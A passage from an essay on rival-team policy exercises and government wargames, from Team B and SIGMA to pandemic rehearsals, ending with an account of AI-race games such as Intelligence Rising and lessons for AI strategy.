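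Congress came closest with the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which it created in the defence authorisation act for 2019. Three teams examined three approaches to cyber security: deterring attackers, engaging them continuously, and building international norms of behaviour. The commission combined elements of all three into a strategy it called layered cyber deterrence. It had no president to choose between the teams and had to persuade a divided Congress instead.

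The commission made 82 recommendations in March 2020, and its successor project, CSC 2.0, has counted how many the government carries out. By September 2022, the government had fully implemented 25 of them, or 30.5 per cent (Edwards, 2024, *Cyberspace Solarium Commission Report*). The share reached 48 per cent in 2024, then fell to about 35 per cent in the October 2025 report, the first significant reversal, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. That report, *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma, 2025), rated another 34 per cent as nearing implementation and 17 per cent as on track.

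This is much better evidence of influence than Solarium left, because somebody wrote down the recommendations and kept checking on them. The fall also shows why one count soon after a report is not enough, since a later government can undo what an earlier one did. But the percentages cover the whole commission, so they can't show whether the three teams found anything that an ordinary panel of experts would have missed. They also can't show whether the government would have adopted some of the measures anyway, and they count a minor administrative change the same as a major new law.

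Contests on AI have so far taken other forms. The organisers of one public competition asked for written plans that would cope with AGI arriving within two to four years, and promised that expert judges would help refine and combine the best parts. Solarium's teams refused to combine theirs, and no decision-maker is waiting for the essay writers' results. As of December 2026, no government is publicly known to have held a competing-team exercise on its overall AI strategy. One could have taken place in secret, since the first public mention of Solarium, in *Fortune* magazine, came nearly three years after the teams met.

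## Team B, 1976: a rival assessment that moved policy and was often wrong

The teams in Project Solarium disagreed most about Soviet intentions, and in 1976 the US government held another contest on that subject. The CIA gave three panels, made up largely of outsiders, the secret data behind its estimates of Soviet nuclear forces and let them draw their own conclusions. The panel that became known as Team B concluded that Soviet leaders wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war. Its view soon became respectable in Washington, but most of its claims that anyone could later check were wrong.

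### Why the advisers wanted a second opinion

The contest was over the National Intelligence Estimates, the reports in which the CIA, the State Department and the military services give the president a joint judgement, though any agency could record a dissent. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outsiders that included the physicist Edward Teller, thought the estimates had understated the Soviet missile build-up for years.

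The board had good grounds for this. Raymond Garthoff, who had worked on the estimates in the late 1950s, reviews the forecasts in the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*. In 1964 the agencies expected the Soviet Union to have 400 to 700 intercontinental missile launchers by mid-1970, but it had 1,371. In 1966 they expected 800 to 1,200 by mid-1976, but it had 1,601. They had assumed that Moscow would settle for enough missiles to deter an attack, although the United States had already decided on more than 1,000 for the same purpose. A few years before these forecasts, the agencies had overestimated Soviet forces, reporting a missile lead that did not exist.

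In August 1975 the board asked President Ford for a "competitive analysis". Ford doubted that the agencies could produce a real rival to their own estimate, and Henry Kissinger doubted that outsiders knew enough to write one. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, persuaded the board to first examine an estimate already in progress. The board found weaknesses in it and repeated the request in April 1976, after George H. W. Bush had replaced Colby. Bush replied "let her fly!! OK" to the draft ground rules on 26 May, according to source notes in the State Department's *Intelligence and the Experiment in Competitive Analysis*.

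The timing helped the board, because that same month the CIA doubled its estimate of Soviet defence spending without changing its count of Soviet weapons. The defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, told Ford that the CIA had underestimated Soviet spending and overestimated its efficiency, which made "no difference in their force strength". The new figure mainly reflected Soviet weapons costing more than analysts had thought, but it was easy to misread as a doubling of the threat.

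Cherne set out twelve sensible ground rules in *Letter From the Chairman of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board*. The official estimators would be the A Team. Three B Teams would work separately, with the same information and deadline. The two sides would then swap drafts, meet to defend their evidence, revise what they wished and comment on each other's work in writing. The letter stated twice that the discussions were not meant to produce a compromise. Senior readers would get the official estimate and the rival papers together.

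### Choosing people for their opinions

Cherne's rules required the B Team members to have expert knowledge and did not mention their opinions. Opinion was also a criterion for choosing the panel on Soviet objectives, led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia. The panel's report, the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), states that the members were "deliberately selected" from analysts known to take "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies did.

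The question was biased in the same direction. The panel had to determine whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the estimates allowed, and if so, why the estimators had missed it. Nobody was asked whether a good case could be made that Soviet aims were less ambitious. A clever team can make a good case for most things, so the panel was very likely to answer yes.

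Pipes's colleagues included Lieutenant General Daniel Graham, the political scientist William Van Cleave and the future deputy defence secretary Paul Wolfowitz. At the first meeting, on 18 August, Pipes still hoped to recruit Paul Nitze, according to the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976). Nitze did join. He had argued in *Foreign Affairs* that January that Moscow was pursuing nuclear superiority despite the arms control talks.

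Team B's view was not new to the government. Air Force intelligence had been writing since about 1960, usually in dissenting footnotes, that the Soviet Union sought decisive superiority. Its chief in 1976, Major General George Keegan, briefed the panel. The exercise gave this old minority opinion its own report, signed by well-known people. The State Department had dissented in the opposite direction, arguing that Moscow was mostly trying not to fall behind, but its view was not given a panel.

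The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) supported the idea of outside review but concluded that the membership of the objectives panel had "predetermined" the outcome. It also includes three senators' separate views, which contain the best short argument over how to pick such a team. Gary Hart called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the official estimate bleaker. He pointed out that the estimators already disagreed among themselves, and that the Defense Department had more people on the A Team than the CIA did.

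Daniel Patrick Moynihan replied that the panel's purpose was to find out why the estimates had gone wrong, so it made sense to choose people who had disagreed with them. He suggested that a similar panel in 1962 would rightly have consisted of people who had doubted the missile gap. This is a good defence of a red team, because a group that only looks for faults can be one-sided without doing much harm, as long as readers treat its findings as possible faults. But Pipes's panel also wrote its own account of what the Soviet Union wanted, and for that purpose it would have been worth adding a second panel with the opposite leaning.

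### Measuring missiles and reading minds

The other two panels had narrower questions. One studied Soviet defences against low-flying aircraft. The other studied missile accuracy, which determined whether Soviet warheads could destroy American Minuteman missiles in their silos, and concluded that the estimates had underrated Soviet progress. Both sides could argue from the same radar records and test flights. The Senate committee found real give-and-take in these sessions and judged that both technical panels had contributed constructively.

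The sessions on Soviet objectives went badly. The agencies sent fairly junior specialists to face what the committee called "prestigious and articulate" authorities, and the two sides had little exchange on the broad issues. The panel was loosely supervised. It spent much of its time criticising estimates from as far back as the early 1960s, although the board and Bush had agreed that it would write alternatives to parts of the 1976 estimate. Its members had twelve weeks at most, and admitted that this was too short.

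The panel mainly accused the estimators of "mirror-imaging", assuming that Soviet leaders thought as Americans would in their place. American officials mostly regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide, so they assumed Moscow did too. The panel thought Soviet leaders prepared for nuclear war as if it were unavoidable and would strike first if it looked imminent. It warned that the threat might peak between 1980 and 1983.

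The evidence about Soviet motives could support almost any view of them, and it is hard to imagine a statement from Moscow that Team B would have counted against its conclusion. In its report to the CIA, the panel took Soviet leaders' aggressive public statements as a guide to their real aims, arguing that a communist government could not mislead its own officials without causing confusion. When Soviet leaders said something milder to Westerners in private, the panel assumed that they were trying to influence foreign opinion.

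The panel could also treat missing evidence as a sign of a threat. The agencies had found no sign that the Soviets had a new way to detect submarines without using sound, and Garthoff reports that the panel considered this ominous rather than reassuring.

### What happened to the official estimate

The final estimate came out on 21 December 1976. Its main text said that the Soviet Union was striving for forces that would leave it better off than the United States if war occurred, but did not say whether Soviet leaders thought this was realistic. The military services dissented, saying the leaders considered it attainable, and the State Department dissented in the other direction.

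Five days later, *The New York Times* reported the new estimate, and press accounts spread the claim that Team B had turned it around "180 degrees". The Senate committee said this was incorrect. Garthoff also judges the direct effect small. He thinks the exercise encouraged the Air Force and made some CIA wording more cautious, but that new evidence led to the later changes that seemed to follow Team B's criticisms of particular weapons. By March 1980, the estimate's main text was again describing approximate nuclear parity and mutual deterrence.

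The exercise may have had a better effect on a companion paper that Bush sent out in January 1977. In *Memorandum From the Director of Central Intelligence*, Bush noted that there was "very little hard evidence" about Soviet objectives for strategic forces, and he wanted the paper to help readers understand the argument rather than to settle it. He thought that listing each agency's differences would get in the reader's way, so the paper set out two general lines of argument without making the agencies choose between them. In one, Moscow saw decisive superiority as a practical goal, and in the other, it was taking advantages where it could find them. A president who read the paper would at least have known what the agencies disagreed about. According to an internal memo in the CIA's files, there had been little demand for deep analysis of Soviet objectives before the contest, but that had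 since changed.

### Team B and the CIA against the later record

Garthoff checked the claims of Pipes's panel after the Soviet Union had collapsed, using declassified papers. He found that nearly all the panel's criticisms of the official estimate were wrong.

| Subject | Team B in 1976 | What happened, or what analysts later found |
|---|---|---|
| Backfire bomber | Probably 500 built by early 1984, usable against the United States | The Soviet Union had 235, and deployed them for missions in Europe and Asia |
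| Mobile missiles | The intercontinental SS-16 programme would continue, and Moscow could quickly convert the shorter-range SS-20 | Moscow deployed no SS-16s and converted no SS-20s |
| Missile accuracy | High enough to endanger American missiles in their silos | Analysts found in 1983 that they had been overestimating it |
| Economic limits | None on strategic forces in the foreseeable future | Defence spending had grown about 2 per cent a year since 1976, and weapons purchases hardly at all |
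| Civil defence | Moscow could hold its losses in a nuclear war to an acceptable level | By a later CIA estimate, 15 million would die at once even with full sheltering and evacuation, and 85 million with little preparation |

The last row compares one estimate with another, because the war never happened. The other rows are fair tests, and every error in them exaggerated the danger. The threat also did not peak when Team B predicted. In 1980 the United States still had 9,200 strategic warheads to the Soviet Union's 6,000. In 1981 Soviet intelligence began an alert for a surprise attack by the United States and NATO, which suggests that the Soviet government did not think it was winning.

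The Backfire error came partly from mirror-imaging. The panel argued that the bomber's limited range did not matter, since the US Air Force planned to refuel its own FB-111 in flight and use it against the Soviet Union. It admitted that the Soviets had few tanker aircraft and had practised refuelling very little. Soviet planners worried about enemies on their borders in Europe and Asia and built bombers for that threat. The official estimators had also failed to understand this priority for two decades.

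Garthoff isn't a neutral judge, because he had helped write the estimates and later advised the American delegation at the arms talks that Team B distrusted. He is sometimes too hard on the panel. For example, he calls demonstrably untrue its claim that there was no evidence of Soviet leaders embracing mutual assured destruction, the American doctrine that each side is safest when neither could survive a nuclear war. But in January 1977 all the agencies agreed that the Soviets had never accepted that doctrine, although the Soviets recognised mutual deterrence as a fact. Soviet military writing also called for the ability to fight and win. The panel's mistake was probably to treat what generals wrote as what the leadership expected to achieve. Garthoff concedes that the evidence still cannot fully settle the question.

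The CIA's own record was mixed. Every year from 1974 to 1986, the estimates it wrote with the other agencies overstated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its strategic forces, the opposite of the error in its 1960s estimates. In 1975 they forecast that the Soviet Union would replace 94 per cent of its old heavy bombers by 1985, but it replaced about 15 per cent. From 1978 to 1985 even their lowest forecasts for warheads were too high. The CIA also believed until 1982 that Soviet defence spending was growing by 4 or 5 per cent a year, about twice the real rate.

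The board had therefore noticed a real error, but an old one. By the time Pipes's panel met, the estimates were already starting to overstate the Soviet threat, and the panel made them more alarmist still. Garthoff says a more imaginative "Team C" was needed in 1976. Such a team might have asked whether the Soviet economy could carry the military burden for another fifteen years.

Senator Malcolm Wallop complained that the Senate committee had judged the procedure but refused to say which side was right. He had a point, because a fair procedure can still produce a wrong estimate. Moynihan proposed judging each argument by how well it predicted and explained events. Both men expected Team B to do well on such a test, but it did badly over the next ten years.

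### The leaks and the defence build-up

Details of the contest reached reporters while it was under way, against the orders of both Bush and Cherne. The Senate committee could not establish who was responsible. The leaks mattered because readers learned that eminent experts had examined the secret files and come away alarmed, but couldn't check the bomber forecasts or read the CIA's reply.

In November 1976 a group of prominent hawks launched the Committee on the Present Danger, which campaigned for higher defence spending and against the arms talks. Pipes, Nitze and Van Cleave all belonged to it. Garthoff notes that some of the advisory board's hard-line members were already organising the committee while they pressed for the contest, so it did not grow out of Team B's findings. Team B gave the people behind both efforts an official report and access to secret data, which a campaign group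 could not have obtained for itself.

Opinion in Washington moved quickly towards the panel's view. In February 1978 Moynihan wrote that the view had gone "from heresy to respectability, if not orthodoxy". Defence spending began to rise under President Carter and rose much faster under Ronald Reagan. Reagan put Pipes on his National Security Council staff and made William Casey, a former member of the advisory board, director of central intelligence.

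Anne Cahn, the contest's main historian, gives Team B a large share of the credit, or blame, for the policy shift that followed. She and John Prados examined the link in *Team B: The Trillion Dollar Experiment* (Cahn and Prados, 1993), and her 1998 book *Killing Detente* treats the exercise as part of a successful right-wing campaign against cooperation with Moscow. Pipes also thought it had mattered a great deal. In *Team B: The Reality Behind the Myth* (Pipes, 1986), he connected it with the American move away from mutual assured destruction, and he noted that there was little fuss when Reagan's defence secretary said that anyone in his job who did not prepare to prevail in a nuclear war should be impeached. Cahn and Pipes disagree about almost everything except Team B's importance, but both have reason to rate it highly, Cahn as a critic looking for the origin of a costly mistake and Pipes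 as a participant looking back on his own work.

The build-up had other strong causes that did not depend on the contest. The Soviet Union had deployed a great many missiles. Its missile tests in late 1977 and early 1978 went better than American analysts expected, which led them to predict that the Minuteman force would be vulnerable by 1980 or 1981. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. When Pipes reached the White House and asked what the CIA had done with his panel's report, the new administration did not pursue the matter, which suggests that it did not need the report to justify its plans. Team B probably made an alarming view of Soviet intentions respectable sooner than events alone would have, but it would be hard to attribute any particular missile or budget to it.

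The report still has admirers. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reprinted parts of it with an introduction arguing that American analysts continue to make some of the mistakes it identified.

The main lesson for AI strategy is that a contest can help change policy even if its conclusions are wrong, and that disputes about a rival's intentions are the easiest for one faction to capture. Suppose the White House asked a panel whether a good case could be made that China is secretly racing to superintelligence. If the organisers chose members who already believed it, the panel could treat Chinese speeches about AI leadership as sincere, Chinese offers of talks as deception, and the lack of evidence for a secret project as proof that it was well hidden. A leaked summary might then do more to start a race than anything China had done. The organisers could reduce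 this danger by giving a second panel the opposite brief and asking both to write down beforehand what they would expect to see if they were wrong. They could also give separate technical panels the questions whose answers somebody could eventually check, such as how many advanced chips China has or how much electricity a particular data centre uses.

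## Government wargames and what was done with their findings

In wargames, people play the adversary, whereas nobody played the Soviet Union in Project Solarium or Team B. A few government wargames are famous for predicting a war or a pandemic. Organisers and players often believe that their games also changed policy, but the evidence for this ranges from documents written at the time to participants' memories and stories with no traceable source.

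### Rehearsing the war with Japan

Between the world wars, students at the US Naval War College played well over a hundred simulated campaigns, most against Japan. Officers commanded both sides, and umpires used tables and dice to calculate the damage from guns and torpedoes. In early games, the American fleet often steamed straight across the Pacific to save the Philippines and arrived damaged, short of fuel and far from a repair yard. Later players captured islands on the way and built bases on them, which is roughly how the Navy fought Japan in World War II.

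The Navy's war plan moved in the same direction during the 1930s, but planners in Washington were also calculating fuel and shipping needs themselves. The influence of the games is easier to trace in naval aviation. Captain Joseph Reeves headed the college's tactics department in the mid-1920s, when games there suggested that a carrier should launch many aircraft at once instead of a few at a time. In 1925 he took command of the battle fleet's aircraft and drilled the crew of the experimental carrier *Langley* until they could operate far more planes than before. Friedman's *Winning a Future War* (2017), published by the Navy, covers the link between gaming and victory in the Pacific. Reeves is a good example of that link because he could act on the finding himself and because records from the 1920s support his case.

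A famous remark by Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, is weaker evidence. He said that nothing in the war had surprised him except the kamikaze attacks, because officers had played it out so thoroughly. Jacob Ganz of the Hoover Institution repeats this in the institution's panel discussion of wargames, *To War or Not to War* (2024). Nimitz was speaking about 15 years after the war, to the Naval War College, where the games had been played, and he can't have meant it literally. In August 1942 Japanese ships sank four Allied cruisers in one night off Savo Island, and American officers kept underestimating the range of Japanese torpedoes for months afterwards.

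The story still matters in Washington. According to War on the Rocks, Pentagon leaders drew parallels with the years between the world wars when they pushed for more wargaming in 2015. The games from that period deserve some of their reputation, but Nimitz's remark is a participant's memory that became a legend.

### SIGMA and the bombing of North Vietnam

The Pentagon's Joint War Games Agency held ten games about Southeast Asia between 1962 and 1967 under the name SIGMA. The two best known took place in April and September 1964, while President Lyndon Johnson's advisers were debating whether to bomb North Vietnam. The April game lasted four days and had three teams of about 15 people, according to the catalogue entry for the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Memorandum to Planning Group Members May 19, 1964* (1964). The blue team played the United States and South Vietnam, the red team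 North Vietnam and the Viet Cong guerrillas, and the yellow team China. Each team sent written orders to a control group of experts, who decided what happened and updated the scenario.

The American teams repeatedly tried and failed to bomb North Vietnam into giving up. *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) quotes the director of a 1964 game as judging that the North could probably absorb any punishment from South Vietnamese air and commando raids while keeping up its pressure on the South. The red players of 1962 had explained that they meant to win even if it took years, while the Americans seemed to want only to avoid losing.

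Events largely bore this out. Sustained bombing began on 2 March 1965, and the United States eventually sent more than 500,000 troops, as the games had suggested. One game had Marines landing at Da Nang on 26 February 1965, ten days before they did. That date may have been so close partly because the game's designers knew American contingency plans, but the games' prediction that the bombing would fail was a real finding about how the enemy would behave.

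SIGMA is also one of the few games discussed in a document from the time. On 31 May 1964, Under Secretary of State George Ball sent Secretary of State Dean Rusk a list of hard questions about the plans, titled *Letter From the Under Secretary of State (Ball)*. He asked why the government was considering air action against North Vietnam when a recent wargame had "demonstrated the ineffectiveness of such a tactic". Colleagues had told him that the game was crudely played and its 60-day span too short. Ball found these answers "not wholly satisfactory" because nobody had applied the game's lessons to the new plans.

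Ball also told Rusk that he and a colleague, Alexis Johnson, who had played in the game, had considerably slowed the plan to expand the war. This is good evidence that officials used the game in an argument, but weaker evidence that the game caused the delay, because the president already wanted to keep Vietnam out of the news until the November election. Ball asked five other questions in his letter, on subjects such as the effect of bombing on South Vietnam and the danger of being forced into a conference, and he could have asked most of them without the game.

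Other players rejected the result. General Curtis LeMay, who ran the Air Force, thought the game gave too little weight to air power, and McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, found it too pessimistic. LeMay's objection had some merit, and the historian Mark Moyar develops it in the Hoover discussion. The games mostly tested graduated pressure, in which bombing increases slowly to send a signal, while the Joint Chiefs wanted to hit hard at once. Moyar thinks the heavy bombing of 1972 shows that hitting hard could work. By then, however, the United States was withdrawing and asking for much less than it had wanted in 1964.

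It isn't clear whether President Johnson ever heard the result. Schneider and Ganz have found no evidence that it reached anyone above Defense Secretary Robert McNamara. A newspaper article in the CIA's files, *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam*, cites a former State Department official, Robert Johnson, who recalled that the president had "probably" read a 1964 finding that escalation would neither intimidate Hanoi nor save the Saigon government. But he was describing a secret study by officials from several agencies, which may have been separate from SIGMA despite the headline. Readers who assume the study and the wargame were the same can easily conclude that the president saw the wargame's result and ignored it.

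By the end of 1964, the options that reached President Johnson gave him little opportunity to act on the wargame's finding. All of them included more pressure on North Vietnam, according to *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 2c*, part of the Defense Department's secret history of the war, and his advisers had rejected withdrawal almost without discussing it. The next game began on 26 July 1965, too late to influence the decision to send large numbers of troops, which Johnson had in effect made days earlier and announced on the 28th. The organisers had planned a final briefing of a few hours for senior officials, who cut it to 30 minutes. The game's director complained about this in three paragraphs of his report.

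William Bundy, McGeorge's brother and a senior official on Asia, later called the planning of spring 1964 an "emotional safety valve" for people who might otherwise have pressed the president to act. Schneider suspects that the games served the same purpose, keeping the Joint Chiefs busy while Johnson put off the decision. Her suspicion rests on Bundy's memory of the wider planning effort and on inference, but it would explain why such senior people kept playing games whose results nobody seemed to want.

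### Proud Prophet and limited nuclear war

Proud Prophet began on 13 June 1983 and involved several hundred people over 12 days of play. Thomas Schelling proposed it and led the umpires. The blue side used NATO doctrine and a realistic version of the American nuclear war plan, while the red side used Soviet war plans as American specialists understood them. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, secretly made the top American decisions through two stand-ins.

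Frank Jones reconstructs the game in War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, mainly from the recollections of two participants, Phillip Karber and Paul Bracken. The Soviet side attacked Western Europe and used chemical weapons against air bases. When NATO's line began to break, Weinberger ordered the use of small nuclear artillery shells, expecting a limited strike to bring a ceasefire. The Soviet players fired back, and both sides escalated to larger weapons, although they had a hotline and kept explaining their actions to each other. The game ended in all-out nuclear war and half a billion deaths.

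Bracken, who chronicled Proud Prophet, recalls that Weinberger and Vessey immediately rejected several strategic ideas, including early use of nuclear weapons and launching missiles on warning of an attack. Popular accounts go further and credit the game with ending American plans for limited nuclear war. Readers can't check these accounts against the Pentagon's report on the game, because censors removed the findings and their implications before releasing it.

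The few available documents fit poorly with the popular claim that the game ended planning for protracted nuclear war. In March 1982 Weinberger had signed guidance that embraced "protracted nuclear war", and in May President Reagan ordered the military to develop the ability to sustain one, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Protracted Nuclear War*. If the game had ended such planning, a new directive should have followed soon after, but Reagan's 1981 directive on the use of nuclear weapons stayed in force until President Clinton replaced it in 1997. NATO also kept the option of using nuclear weapons first.

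The leaders' language is no better as evidence, because Reagan had already declared in April 1982, more than a year before the game, that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Bracken, who took part in the game, remembers two men changing their minds, and Weinberger may well have come away shaken. But the claim that the game ended limited nuclear planning is a legend.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

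Millennium Challenge tested new ideas about how American forces could defeat an enemy quickly with better information and precise strikes. US Joint Forces Command ran it in July and August 2002, combining computer simulation with live exercises by thousands of troops. It cost about $250 million. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded the red side, which represented a Gulf state resembling Iran or Iraq.

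Van Riper sent orders by motorcycle courier instead of by radio, which American forces expected to intercept. After receiving an ultimatum, he struck first with massed cruise missiles and small boats, sinking 16 American ships in the simulation, including an aircraft carrier. The umpires restored the fleet and restarted the game. They also told his side to expose some of its air defences and to let aircraft carrying American troops come in unharmed. Van Riper stopped commanding the red side in protest, and the Americans won.

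He and the organisers have disagreed ever since about whether this was cheating. General Peter Pace, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued that ending the exercise on the first day would have wasted nearly two weeks of experiments, and live troops were waiting to practise their landings. That is a reasonable defence of refloating the ships, but it doesn't justify treating the rest of the exercise as a test of the new ideas. The command conceded in its own report, which became public years later, that restrictions on the red side had eventually scripted the American victory.

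Evidence from later wars partly supports Van Riper. Ukraine has sunk Russian warships with missiles and small drone boats, although American destroyers in the Red Sea shot down most of what Yemen's Houthi forces fired at them between 2023 and 2025. The evidence that his success changed policy is weak. The command kept promoting one of the ideas, effects-based operations, until its new head, General James Mattis, dropped it in 2008, citing Israel's difficulties in Lebanon in 2006. The Navy already had reason to fear small boats after the suicide attack on the destroyer *Cole* in 2000, although people often credit the game with teaching it to fear swarms of them.

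### Two rehearsals for a pandemic

In October 2016 more than 950 people from the British government, the health service and local emergency bodies took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal for a severe flu pandemic. Ministers joined mock emergency meetings set in the seventh week of the outbreak. The organisers concluded that Britain's plans and capacity were not enough for a severe pandemic and listed 22 detailed lessons on matters such as social care and coping with large numbers of deaths.

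The government set up a board to act on the exercise's lessons. The board drafted emergency legislation that later became the basis of the Coronavirus Act 2020. But the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found in its first report, published in July 2024, that much of the other work had stalled, partly because officials moved to preparing for a no-deal Brexit. The board did not meet for about a year. Early in the pandemic, ministers gave the impression that officials had acted on the exercise, but a count from June 2020 showed only 8 of the 22 lessons as complete. Some former ministers told the Inquiry that the Brexit work had also helped by improving medical supply chains and training staff for emergencies.

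Cygnus was narrower than its reputation suggests. It assumed that a flu had already spread everywhere, so its players had little reason to ask how to stop it. The Inquiry criticised Britain's pandemic strategy as a whole for the same assumption. Alice, a much smaller exercise in February 2016, had used a coronavirus, and its participants had asked for work on quarantine and on South Korea's experience of contact tracing. Fully implementing the recommendations from Cygnus would have helped hospitals and care homes, but the work requested after Alice was closer to what Britain lacked in early 2020.

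The American counterpart, Crimson Contagion, ran from January to August 2019 under the Department of Health and Human Services. Officials from 12 states and many federal agencies responded to an imaginary flu that travellers had brought from China to Chicago. The flu was forecast to make 110 million Americans ill and kill 586,000. Officials argued about which agency was in charge, and states could not get enough masks and ventilators. A draft report that October recorded these problems, along with a lack of money and domestic factories.

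Covid reached the country three months later. A government could have settled who was in charge in that time, though it could not have built a mask industry. When *The New York Times* revealed the draft in March 2020, the White House replied that it had responded to the exercise with a September 2019 executive order on flu vaccines. The order exists and the timing fits, but the claim came from officials defending their record, and the exercise had shown more obvious needs than better flu vaccines.

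### Why famous games look prophetic

Schneider warned the Hoover audience against judging a game by whether it predicted the future (Hoover Institution, 2024). One reason is that people choose which games to remember after they know what happened.

Suppose governments hold 300 games, each of which produces a dramatic warning, and 5 per cent of the warnings, or 15, come true by luck. Historians then write about 12 of the games that were right and only 3 of the 285 that were wrong. A reader who knows only the games in the histories will find that 80 per cent of them were right, although the games had no predictive value.

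The real games included many wrong forecasts that are now forgotten. The Naval War College also rehearsed wars against Britain. In SIGMA's April 1964 game, Ho Chi Minh flew to New York in peasant dress and showed the United Nations photographs of civilians killed by American bombs. No such visit took place. In Schneider's summary of the 1965 game, bombing brings China into the war. China did send engineers and anti-aircraft troops to the North, but its soldiers never fought in the South. Admirers of SIGMA usually quote the date of the Marine landing and leave out the game's errors.

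Selection also distorts the evidence on how much wargames influence governments. If Johnson had listened to Ball and stayed out of Vietnam, SIGMA would now look like an alarmist game about a war that never happened. The famous cases over-represent warnings that were right and ignored, so they can't show how often governments ignore good warnings.

### What the reviews found

The Pentagon has no complete register of its wargames and their results, which would solve much of this problem. *Defense Analysis* (2023), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reviewed wargames that the Pentagon held between 2017 and 2021. The Pentagon had set up a central repository in 2015, but most organisations did not have to use it, and some wargaming officials did not know it existed. Some results went unrecorded, and others were never shared outside the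 office that had paid for them.

Defence officials told GAO that it is difficult to link any one game to a specific policy, and that nobody should justify a major decision with a single game. They prefer a series of games (SIGMA had ten) combined with other research. Staff at wargaming centres likewise told Wong, Bae and colleagues (2019) that games had the most impact as part of a series or a larger research effort. This is sensible advice, and experimental wargames take it further by repeating one game many times. But combining games with other work also makes any one game's influence very hard to disprove, since an organiser can always say that the game contributed to a broader process.

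GAO also heard that sponsors can distort results. Some of the Pentagon's game staff work for the officials whose ideas they are testing, and contractors want to be hired again. One military command described an aerospace company's game that seemed to favour buying systems the company sold. Millennium Challenge had a related problem because the command that developed the new ideas also ran the test.

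The clearest recent claim in GAO's report that wargames influenced decisions comes from the Marine Corps. In 2020 the service began a ten-year reorganisation that eliminates or reduces some types of unit, and its published updates cite wargames as part of the evidence for what it chose to buy and give up. It wrote those updates while the reorganisation was under way, but it was defending a controversial plan that Van Riper and other retired generals had attacked.

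### Which games changed something

| Exercise | Senior players | Time to act | Action the finding pointed to | Freedom of the red side | Best evidence of a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval War College | Future commanders | Years | Launch aircraft in large numbers; capture bases on the way | Wide | Records from the time, for naval aviation |
| SIGMA, 1964 | Yes | Months | Don't rely on bombing | Wide | A letter showing its use in argument, but no changed decision |
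| Proud Prophet | Yes, in secret | No deadline | Drop early use of nuclear weapons | Wide | Participants' memories |
| Millennium Challenge | Yes | Years | Defend the fleet against massed attack | Wide until the restart | Little beyond legend |
| Cygnus | Yes | Three years | 22 lessons | No opponent | Records from the time, for some lessons |
| Crimson Contagion | Yes | Months | Settle who is in charge; secure supplies | No opponent | A White House statement made afterwards |

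These cases give little support for organisers' tendency to prioritise senior players. SIGMA involved some of the most powerful officials in Washington, and Schneider and Ganz report that the games made both Ball and the CIA director, John McCone, less confident in bombing and escalation. But LeMay, McGeorge Bundy and McNamara dismissed the games, and there is little sign that the games changed a major decision. At Newport the players were mostly mid-career officers, who had ten or twenty years to rise to positions where they could use what they had learned. Senior people may still be worth including, because any who are persuaded can act at once.

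Some findings came too late to be used, such as those of the SIGMA game of July 1965. The 1964 games came early enough, but their finding that bombing would not work didn't fit the choices under discussion. The alternatives were to withdraw, which Johnson's advisers had ruled out, or to fight a much larger war. Acting on Reeves's finding required only a commander willing to drill his crews. Acting on the unfinished lessons of Cygnus required money and staff for several years, and a government busy with Brexit kept moving the staff elsewhere.

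Letting the red team play freely affects whether a finding is worth acting on more than whether anyone acts on it. The restrictions on the red team in Millennium Challenge made the final American victory nearly worthless as evidence, but the command kept using the ideas the exercise had tested. A red team that wins too easily gives critics an excuse to dismiss the result, as Ball found when colleagues called the game crude.

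Schneider and Ganz judged in 2024 that recent games about a war over Taiwan had not yet influenced the Pentagon's bureaucracy or led it to build up its munitions stocks. They point out that the games have appeared in major newspapers and included members of Congress, so no White House could miss them. Such publicity might make a game's warnings harder to suppress.

Games about AI are likely to produce both kinds of findings. If a game showed that an American sprint to superintelligence would provoke Chinese sabotage, that finding would meet the same resistance as SIGMA if the president were considering only how fast to race. It would be much easier to act on a finding that no official has clear authority to shut down a compromised data centre, because Congress could assign that authority without first agreeing on a strategy.

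## Games about the race to advanced AI

Researchers have run games about the race to advanced AI since about 2017. The best documented are Intelligence Rising, which came out of Oxford and Cambridge, the "Day After AGI" exercises at RAND, and a tabletop exercise from the AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2040*. In the games that can end well or badly, the world has usually fared better when the United States and China cooperated than when they raced. The designers mostly expected this result, so their rules may have partly produced it.

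### How Intelligence Rising works

Intelligence Rising usually has four teams of two or three people. They play the governments of the United States and China, an American company such as Alphabet or Microsoft, and a Chinese one such as Tencent or Baidu. Each team has its own win conditions, and in some outcomes everyone loses. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) calls the teams' goal "radically transformative AI", meaning AI, such as AGI, that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

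Each turn covers two years and goes roughly like this:

1. The teams negotiate with one another.
2. Each team chooses two policy actions, which can be anything from a visa scheme to a naval blockade, and divides its research capacity among AI projects. It can keep these choices secret, and no team knows what the others have chosen.
3. The facilitator decides what happens, all at once. Each team has a budget and ratings for soft, hard and cyber power, and dice settle many of the contests between them.
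4. Successful research moves the teams up a technology tree with four levels. New AI products also cause problems, such as disinformation or unemployment, which lower a score for global stability unless somebody deals with them.

Every second turn the United States holds a presidential election, which the facilitator settles with dice after allowing for the state of the country.

If Alphabet is ahead, the Chinese team might use a secret action to break into its systems and copy its research. The facilitator weighs the two sides' cyber power, rolls the dice and privately tells the Chinese team what it got. Alphabet's players may not find out about the theft until the last turn, when China turns out to have the same AI.

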